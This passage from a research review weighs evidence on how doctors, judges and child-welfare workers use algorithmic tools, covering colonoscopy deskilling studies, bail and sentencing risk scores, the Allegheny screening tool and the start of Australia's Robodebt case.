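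The fall comes from a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised one, and every centre moved from "before" to "after" at about the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that doctors might have found less simply because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

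Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), so it is unclear how much the fall mattered for patients.

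#### Replies to the Polish study

In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things, such as inspecting parts of the bowel that are hard to see. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate checks of performance with and without it. These precautions are sensible, but the Polish study contains no evidence that the doctors had become better at anything else.

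Another letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. The Polish researchers replied to these letters and to the one by van de Sande and colleagues. They described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result, and called for rigorous trials.

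#### A Norwegian study with a different result

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
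|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed measurably from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small growths, which could be the ones the Polish doctors missed. And the Norwegian result is not precise enough to rule out a loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

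The Norwegian study was not randomised either. All the doctors went through the three periods in the same order, and the less experienced ones examined their last-period patients an average of 17 months after their first-period patients. They may have improved with practice in that time, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that finding reassuring, but three years of ordinary experience could also have offset a loss. Randomising when each doctor started and stopped using the AI would have let researchers compare doctors who had just lost it with doctors who had never had it, during the same months.

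## Natural experiments on what advice changes

Few courts or agencies randomise who receives advice. They usually introduce a tool on a fixed date, or attach a recommendation to every case below a certain score, and researchers can sometimes use the date or the cut-off as a substitute for randomisation. If a county starts scoring defendants on a Wednesday, the people arrested that day probably differ very little from those arrested on Tuesday, so if judges release many more of the Wednesday group, the tool is the likely cause. Defendants with 13 points on a risk table are hardly safer than those with 14. If the tool recommends release only for those with 13 or fewer, a large difference in how judges treat the two groups probably comes from the recommendation.

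The comparison is fair only if nobody can choose which side of the cut-off a case falls on. If an official leaves out a point to bring a sympathetic defendant under the cut-off, the two groups will differ in ways the records don't show. The comparison also fails if something else that affects decisions changes at the same cut-off. Researchers can check whether recorded facts, such as age or earlier convictions, change abruptly there, but they have to assume that unrecorded facts do not.

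### An overnight start in Travis County

In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) use the sudden start of risk scoring in Travis County, Texas, as a natural experiment. On 14 January 2013, the county went from scoring hardly any defendants to scoring about 80% of those booked into jail. It had not advertised the date, so people could not have timed their crimes around it.

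The tool gives points for facts such as age, missed court dates, previous time in jail, employment and drug abuse. An officer of the court interviews the defendant, adds up the points and rates the case as low, moderate or high risk, often with a recommendation. The judge then allows release without payment (a non-financial bond), sets bail that the defendant must pay, or refuses release.

In a 2018 version of the paper, Sloan and colleagues report that the number of bookings did not jump on the start date. They also ran 21 tests for a jump in the defendants' characteristics. Two were statistically significant, but both differences were close to zero. The table shows the range of their main estimates.

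| Outcome | Change when the tool arrived (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Release on a non-financial bond | +2.9 to +4.7 |
| More than two days in jail before trial | −2.5 to −3.5 |
| New arrest for a non-violent crime before trial | About +1 |
| New arrest for a violent crime before trial | −0.1 to −0.4 |

The rise in non-financial bonds and the fall in detention are unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for more non-violent arrests is weak. The researchers also reran the analysis as if the tool had started on each of 910 earlier dates. Only about 2% of these dates showed a larger rise in non-financial bonds, and about 4% showed a larger fall in detention. This supports both findings, though the 910 tests are far from independent because neighbouring dates involve mostly the same defendants.

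The estimated effects on bonds and detention were two to three times larger for poor defendants, who made up about half of the total, than for the rest. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect it, because a defendant who can afford bail goes home whether or not the judge requires it.

In the final version of the paper, non-financial bonds rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Judges and officers had received training around the start date, and they may have paid less attention to the scores as the novelty wore off. The design is poorly suited to studying this decline because, although defendants booked a day apart are easy to compare, many other things about the county may have changed by the following winter.

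### Adding a recommendation to an existing score

The Travis County figures combine the effects of a score, a recommendation and some training. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses a change in Kentucky to study the effect of a recommendation largely by itself.

Kentucky's risk table had 12 questions. Another pending charge added 7 points, for example, and the lack of a verified local address added 2. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer described each case to a judge over the phone and could mention the risk level, but not the exact score. The judge decided within minutes whether to require money for release. Albright calls a decision not to require money "lenient bail".

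From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the scores. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off for the recommendation at 4 points instead of 14.

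Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She first used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who had the recommendation, with the change among high-risk defendants, who did not. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the recommendation. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, an increase of about half.

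Albright then looked at cases near the 14-point cut-off. Even before the law, judges were more lenient just below the cut-off than just above it, because they heard that the defendant's risk was "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer defendants just below it had earlier felony convictions. She therefore subtracted the gap in leniency before the law from the gap after it.

| Gap in lenient bail across the line (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Increase |
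|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk, where the recommendation stops | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate risk, where it applies on both sides | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional, so the 6.2 points may not all be due to the recommendation. The second row shows the effect at the line between low and moderate risk, where only the label changes. That effect was 80% as large before the law as after it (7.9 / 9.9), and Albright infers that judges had heard the level in about 80% of cases before the law. More frequent use of the labels could then account for up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30–40% over the base of 16% for defendants just above the cut-off.

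The 80% is uncertain because the 2.0-point increase it depends on could be due to chance. If judges had previously heard the level in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the lower limit for the recommendation's effect at about zero. Albright's results for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors are more convincing. Any judge could recognise these people as low risk without a tool, yet their rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

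The law was about 150 pages long and, among other changes, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out. She could not separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the legislature's authority behind it, or from that of the small effort of giving a reason for an override, so a recommendation from a software company might have had less effect.

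### Black and white defendants with the same score

A 2024 draft of the paper (Albright 2024) includes an analysis by race that the main text of the 2025 version omits. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants, and the difference appeared even between defendants with identical scores.

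If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75%, and the remainder could have been due to chance. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race.

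For example, suppose one county has 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and its judge grants lenient bail to an extra 20% of each group. Another has 600 white and 400 Black defendants, and its judge grants it to an extra 5% of each. Neither judge treats the two groups differently, so an audit of either one would find no selective adherence. Yet across both counties, the rate of lenient bail rises by 14 percentage points for white defendants and 7 for Black defendants.

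### Advice as protection from blame

Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the Kentucky law, so the law should have changed little if recommendations affected judges only by telling them about risk. Albright's explanation is that the law changed the consequences judges faced for a mistake. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger or lose an election, while nobody can tell whether a person in jail would have committed a crime if released. In an interview for *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), she suggested that after the law, some of the blame for a lenient decision could go to the legislature.

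In her model, a judge grants lenient bail if

risk of misconduct × blame for it < chance that money bail leads to jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

Suppose that half of the people who must pay bail stay in jail, that each person who stays in jail brings the judge 1 unit of criticism, and that a release that goes wrong brings 5. The right-hand side is then 0.5, so the judge is lenient when the risk is below 10%. If a recommendation halves the criticism for a release that goes wrong to 2.5, the limit rises to 20%. A man with a 15% risk will then go home without paying, although nobody has changed their estimate of his risk.

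In effect, the recommendation raises the judge's own ℓ, the weight they give a false positive relative to a false negative. Green and Chen also found a shift in priorities in their loan experiment, but there a score without a recommendation made people more cautious.

Albright supports the explanation with anecdotes. After New York reformed its bail laws, judges there routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man who had received low bail went on to kill people, and a district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the low bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Advice can therefore also increase the blame on a judge who overrides it.

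#### Blame or anchoring

Anchoring could also explain this result. It occurs when merely seeing a number or option pulls people's judgements towards it, as a high asking price can raise the offers for a house. Seeing "lenient bail" could have influenced even judges who never thought about blame. Under either explanation, leniency would increase where the recommendation applied and stay the same where it did not. Because this is what happened, the main result does not show which explanation is correct.

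The differences between judges slightly favour the explanation that a recommendation protects judges from blame over the explanation that it anchors their judgement. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave elected judges less political cover in racially mixed counties, and there is no obvious reason why anchoring would be weaker there. But judges in those counties may also have had more experience, or seen more of the people they released get into trouble, and either could make them harder to influence in any way.

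Anchoring or obedience to the legislature, however, explains the cases without any risk factors more easily than protection from blame does. These defendants rarely get into trouble after release, so judges should need that protection least when releasing them, yet lenient bail rose about as much for them as in the whole sample. Still, judges had been requiring money bail from a third of these defendants, so they may have seen some danger in releasing them.

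Albright also cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and judges' sentences moved with the mistaken figures. Anchoring could explain this, but judges who did not notice the mistake could also have expected the usual protection that comes with following the guidelines.

Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to cope with competing pressures from the institutions around them. This deliberate use fits the blame explanation, but the interviews don't rule out anchoring, which people seldom notice in themselves and so would be unlikely to mention.

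Albright claims only that her results are consistent with the blame explanation. They are good evidence that a recommendation influences judges beyond the information it gives them, but they do not rule out anchoring. A court could distinguish the two explanations by showing judges the recommendation in every case and putting it on the public record in a randomly chosen subset. Judges who want protection from blame should follow the recommendation more often when it is public, whereas anchoring should have the same effect either way.

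### Risk scores and young offenders in Virginia

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that adopting the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores, so judges did pay attention to them.

According to Stevenson's summary for a 2021 lecture at the Harvard Data Science Initiative, judges were told explicitly that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population, but total incarceration did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac also found no detectable improvement in public safety. In the 2019 version of their paper, they report no robust evidence that reoffending fell and some signs that judges used the scores less over time.

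Part of the reason was that judges systematically sentenced young defendants more leniently than their scores implied. The tool gave young people high scores since they reoffend more often. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do.

Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft and have the same record. The tool recommends prison only for the younger man because it predicts that he is more likely to steal again. The judge may accept that prediction and still think the younger man deserves the milder sentence. Counting this as a failure to predict would underestimate the judge's ability to recognise risk. An agency that wanted judges to agree with the tool more often would first have to decide whether youth should count against a defendant, which better predictions cannot settle.

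These decisions also suggest that Virginia's judges cared about more than protecting themselves from blame. If a judge spares a young man with a high score and the man reoffends, critics can point to the score in his file. The judges often took that risk.

### Why the effects differ between places

*Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, a study of tools that guide bail decisions, describes earlier research in which risk assessments fairly consistently led to more release without payment, though the size of the increase varied widely and so did how long it lasted. One reason the size varied is that the advice differed more from judges' existing practice in some places than in others. In Kentucky, the tool recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases when judges were granting it in about a third. Travis County was already known for its efforts to reduce detention, and the reported percentages imply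 that over 60% of its defendants were getting non-financial bonds before it adopted the tool.

The advice also differed in authority. Kentucky law required judges to consider the risk level and to give a reason for an override, while judges in Travis County were free to disregard the advice. Albright mentions a study by David Hausman in which US immigration authorities stopped their tool from recommending release, and releases fell by half. The tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the loss of the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

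Judges may also ignore a tool. A study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute drew on interviews with 23 judges and other legal officials in a state with a sentencing tool intended to reduce imprisonment. Many of the judges dismissed its recommendations as useless, and some didn't know that their courts were supposed to use it. When judges do use a tool, their other aims also affect their decisions, as with young offenders in Virginia.

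The choice of outcome also affects how large a reform looks. Albright's 15-point increase refers to bail orders, while the Travis County study also counted who stayed in jail. Some people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway, so fewer people went free because of the change than had their orders changed.

### Whether the changed decisions were correct

Albright measured the net change in lenient bail decisions. Near the cut-off, about 5 or 6 more defendants in every 100 received lenient bail, but nobody can identify them. Judges might have become more lenient with only those defendants, or more lenient with 10 and stricter with 4. Albright did not assess whether the leniency was right or report whether the additional defendants returned to court.

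Travis County's data on new arrests allow a rough estimate of average errors. The tool kept about 3 more people in every 100 out of jail, and non-violent arrests may have risen by 1 per 100. If the extra arrest came from that group, two of the three people released were not arrested again and one was. If detention counts as the positive decision, false negatives rise by 1 point and false positives fall by 2, so R changes by 1 − 2ℓ. This is an improvement if a needless detention is more than half as bad as a release followed by a non-violent arrest. If the rise in arrests was due to chance, the tool's effect is an improvement at every ℓ. Neither calculation includes missed court dates, which the researchers did not measure.

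Such an average doesn't show whether the judge decided a particular defendant's case correctly. It also applies only to people booked around January 2013, just as Albright's narrower estimate applies only to people with scores near 14. The effect might have been quite different for someone with a score of 2 or someone arrested a year later.

In Virginia, even full information about reoffending would not be enough to determine whether a sentence was wrong. If the 19-year-old steals again, the judge's leniency led to another theft, but that does not make the sentence wrong if the judge was right about how much punishment the 19-year-old deserved.

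## Whether officials' overrides improve decisions

A judge may override a tool's recommendation and release a defendant because the judge knows he has just begun treatment for the addiction behind his arrests, or because the judge likes him. Only the first kind of override is likely to be better than the tool's recommendation. Researchers have tried to find out which kind is more common among bail judges in a large American city and among workers on a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania.

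### Sixty-two bail judges and their tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, as it is in about 16% of cases, and otherwise recommends release, often with regular check-ins.

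The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The tool still influenced their decisions, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. This makes their overrides easier to assess than those of Virginia's sentencing judges, who could also consider how much a young defendant was to blame.

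#### Comparing at the judge's own release rate

A judge may override a tool because she thinks its estimate of a defendant's risk is wrong, or because she accepts the estimate but wants to release more people. Only the first kind of override tests whether she predicts risk better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a version of the tool that released the same share of defendants.

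Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 commit misconduct. The researchers take the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores and estimate how many of them would commit misconduct if released. If the estimate is 10, the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate, and if it is 15, they made them more accurate. A judge who always agrees with the tool about who is riskier will get the same result as the tool, however lenient she is.

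Some of the 80 people with the lowest scores will have been in jail, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. To estimate this, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. Suppose that strict judges release 70% of low-scoring defendants and 12% of those released commit misconduct. The figures are 80% and 12.5% for moderate judges, and 90% and 13% for lenient ones. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.5% for all low-scoring defendants. The researchers repeated this calculation for a range of score cut-offs.

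#### The judges' results

At the judges' own release rates, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool (standard error 0.5). About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

This result depends on the extrapolation. Without it, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. The paper's figures imply that about 14% of the defendants whom the tool recommended for release, and whom judges did release, committed misconduct. The tool would lose its advantage if about 27% of the defendants whom judges detained against its advice would have committed misconduct if released. The extrapolation implies only about 9%, and the upper end of its margin of error implies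 about 23%. The tool's advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This claim is weaker because its standard error is 14 points and it relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released. That estimate implies a rate of about 19% among defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, but about 29% of those in this group whom judges released committed misconduct. Both figures can be right only if the judges detained the safest people in the group, which seems unlikely. The 14.7% may well be too low, which would make random choice look better than it is.

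Two other explanations for the tool's advantage have less support. About 91% of the judges still did worse than the tool when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which makes it less likely that the judges did worse because they cared more about violence than about missed court dates. Judges who predicted better than the tool tended to have smaller racial disparities, which makes it less likely that the others accepted more misconduct for the sake of racial fairness.

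### What distinguished the better judges

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (the correlation was 0.64 after an adjustment for chance variation), so the difference between judges was not just luck. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups, putting a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the tool. As a group, the better judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the tool, while the others increased it by 3.5 points.

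The better judges did not override the tool less often. The two groups had similar experience, politics and demographics, although former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group (standard error 12). Both groups used the facts in the tool's calculation in much the same way. When the researchers trained an algorithm to predict each group's decisions from those facts, the predicted decisions of the two groups were about equally accurate. The better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than their predicted ones, while the other judges' actual decisions were less accurate than theirs. This suggests that information the tool did not use helped the better judges and misled the others.

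The weaker judges were less willing to release people without a telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither fact did much to predict risk. Unrelated cases also influenced them more. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges did not react measurably. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones attached more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

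The weaker judges also required money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points, while the better ones more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. This complicates the claim that the better judges were better at predicting. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she releases the same people.

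Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for a court to reliably identify its better judges and let only them override the tool. Training judges may be more practical, for instance in how to take a defendant's finances into account when setting bail.

Public pressure does not seem to improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. This fits Albright's explanation that judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame, because releasing someone against the tool's advice is riskiest for a judge just before an election.

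### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. The first version calculated two scores, one predicting whether the child would go into foster care and the other whether somebody would report the child again, and showed workers the higher one. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

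For more than a year, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of these scores, often because it read items in a family's record as zero. Researchers could not ethically have deliberately introduced such errors when scoring real reports of abuse. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

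Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher and 15% of the others. This is some evidence that the workers had recognised families who needed help rather than merely guessed the correct score.

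After the tool arrived, officials still investigated about 45% of reports, but they had not simply ignored it, because they investigated more of the families with very high scores and fewer of those with low ones. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The 57% is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the wrongly labelled families the workers would have investigated without the label. Before they had the tool, workers investigated 58% of the families whose records would have triggered the label. The wrongly labelled families were presumably less risky than that group, so the label may have led to some needless investigations, but most of the 57% is probably not due to automation bias.

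These errors may also have been easier to catch than most, because the workers could open the same records and see the history that the tool had missed. If all the facts are correct but the tool gives them the wrong weight, nothing in the file contradicts the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to read these records before the tool existed, and that people hired later might rely on it more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, supports this concern. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived.

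### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of automatically investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71% of reported Black children and 51% of reported white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points.

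The county then sent the researchers corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations and got these results:

| Who would decide | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
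| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The third row is not quite a fair comparison with the second, because the policy in the third row would investigate many more families than the workers did. But the policy in the last row would investigate far fewer families than the workers did and still have a larger gap than theirs, so the difference is probably not due to the choice of threshold.

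However, the gap was about the same before the county introduced the tool as afterwards. The workers' discretion kept the tool from widening the gap but did little to narrow it from its earlier level. A smaller gap is also not necessarily better for children. If Black children in the county were more often in danger, equal rates of investigation would leave some of them unprotected.

It is unclear whether the workers' decisions were more accurate than the tool's. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers using the tool for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and the researchers no longer drew a clear conclusion. The measure is also doubtful because it counts an investigation as correct if the child later enters foster care, which the investigation can lead to.

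### The workers' reasons

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors at the hotline. They often complained that the tool did not properly account for the new allegation. One family had a score of 20, the highest possible, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. Another caseworker recommended investigating a mother of four with a score of only 11, because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, untreated dental problems and past truancy. The caseworker would not have done so for only one or two of these concerns.

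Nine of the 13 workers also thought that the tool scored families with long county records too high. The county has records of families' use of public mental-health services but not of private therapy. Because Black families in the county had more such records on average, workers who corrected for this would reduce the racial gap even if they never thought about race. However, the county's own documents state that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, although related records, such as those from public mental-health care, could still raise it.

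Five caseworkers considered race because they believed that people report Black families too readily. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had never reported the neglect. Others did not mean to affect the racial gap, and a supervisor described its reduction as an unintended outcome.

These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, by which time the county was using a second version of the tool. The researchers also showed the workers figures on the racial gap before asking about it, which may have encouraged them to look for reasons. The observations are stronger evidence, because the researchers watched workers disagree with scores for the reasons they gave.

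It may also have helped that caseworkers gathered the facts and made their own recommendation before they ran the tool. Experiments suggest that people defer less to advice when they form their own view first.

#### Changing the score instead of overriding it

Officials can also depart from a tool by influencing its inputs. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around the pretrial system, mostly in Virginia. Officers there prepare risk scores for judges and may formally override a recommendation if they give written reasons. Some also shape the scores informally. Virginia's tool counts a defendant as employed if he works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he did not care whether the defendant paid tax on the income.

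That officer's reading may be sensible, but another officer could give the same man a higher risk score. The judge would not know that anyone had used discretion, and a researcher who counted overrides by comparing recommendations with decisions would miss it.

### Why the bail study and Dane County disagree

In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool predicted better than most judges. This resembles the pooled laboratory experiments, where people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. In Dane County, however, the judge probably did better than the formula. The city and county studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results.

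| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Developed and updated with local data | National risk scores with a county formula |
| How often it recommended the stricter option | 16% of cases | 36% of hearings |
| Judges | 62, who usually decided from a written report | One, who decided at a hearing with lawyers |
| Decision | Whether the defendant got out of jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
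| Tool's threshold | Moved to match each judge's release rate | Left where the county had set it |
| Unseen outcomes | Estimated by extrapolation | Limited by bounds |

#### The threshold and the cost of a false positive

The same judge can do better or worse than the same tool depending on the threshold. Suppose that 18 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released:

| | Released | False negatives | False positives |
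|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 12 | 14 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 80 | 10 | 12 |
| Tool at its own, stricter threshold | 60 | 6 | 28 |

When the tool releases the same share of people as the judge, it makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is better whatever the value of ℓ, the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. If two arrangements release the same number of people, the one that releases fewer dangerous people must also detain fewer harmless ones.

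At its own threshold, the tool makes 6 fewer false negatives than the judge but 14 more false positives. If ℓ is the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative, the tool is worse than the judge for any ℓ above 6/14, or about 0.43. At ℓ = 1, the judge does better despite being worse at telling defendants apart, because the tool detains too many people.

Something similar may have happened in Dane County, where the formula recommended cash bail in 36% of hearings and the judge ordered it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues' data favour the judge only if a needless cash bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest (ℓ ≥ 1.78). Someone who considers it no worse can therefore accept both studies without contradiction.

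The threshold matters much less in the city, where the tool was about as lenient as the judges. At its own threshold, the tool would have released roughly 84 of every 100 defendants, about 11.6 of whom would have committed misconduct. The judges released 83, about 13.2 of whom committed misconduct. By these estimates, the tool would have done better than the judges at every ℓ even if Angelova and colleagues had not adjusted its threshold.

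Researchers could test this directly with the existing trial data by making Dane County's formula more lenient until it recommended cash bail in only 25% of hearings, then comparing it with the judge again. If the judge still did better, the threshold could not be the whole explanation. However, the bounds might be too wide to give a clear answer.

#### The tools and the judges

The city's tool may have been better than Dane County's, whose scores predicted missed hearings poorly. The city's developers had tested their tool on local defendants, and a more sophisticated machine-learning model would have reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points. But no study has given the same judges both tools, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

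Dane County's judge may also have been unusually good. If judges there vary as much as in the city, one judge's results are weak evidence about the rest, and even in the city about 10% of judges did better than the tool. The hearing could also matter, because the judge in Dane County could listen to the lawyers before deciding, while the judges in the city had usually made up their minds before it began. But a hearing does not guarantee better decisions, since the New York judges studied by Kleinberg and colleagues also saw defendants in person and did worse than an algorithm. Neither study varied how much the judges heard.

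#### What counts as a decision

In the city, a judge who set bail counted as having detained the defendant if he could not pay and as having released him if he did. The weaker judges used money bail more and did particularly badly with it, so some of their errors may reflect who could pay rather than misjudgments of who was dangerous. The Dane County study assessed the judge's order itself, whether or not the defendant could pay.

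All the judges in the city had the tool, so comparing their decisions with the algorithm's recommendations cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it. If the city withdrew the tool because 90% of its judges did worse than the recommendations, it might lose whatever benefit those judges were getting from it. Finding out whether the tool helps judges would require withholding the scores in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did.

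## Official records, inquiries and the legal test of who decides

Much of the evidence about systems in ordinary use comes from court files, audits and public inquiries. These records can show what an experiment cannot, such as who knew a tool was faulty and what managers told staff to do about it. However, governments usually open an inquiry only after something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries are a poor guide to how often such systems fail.

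### Averaged incomes in Australia

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme to find and recover overpaid benefits. The Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly into fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the average was higher, the government could claim a debt.

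Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half of the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, although every figure in both sets of records is correct.

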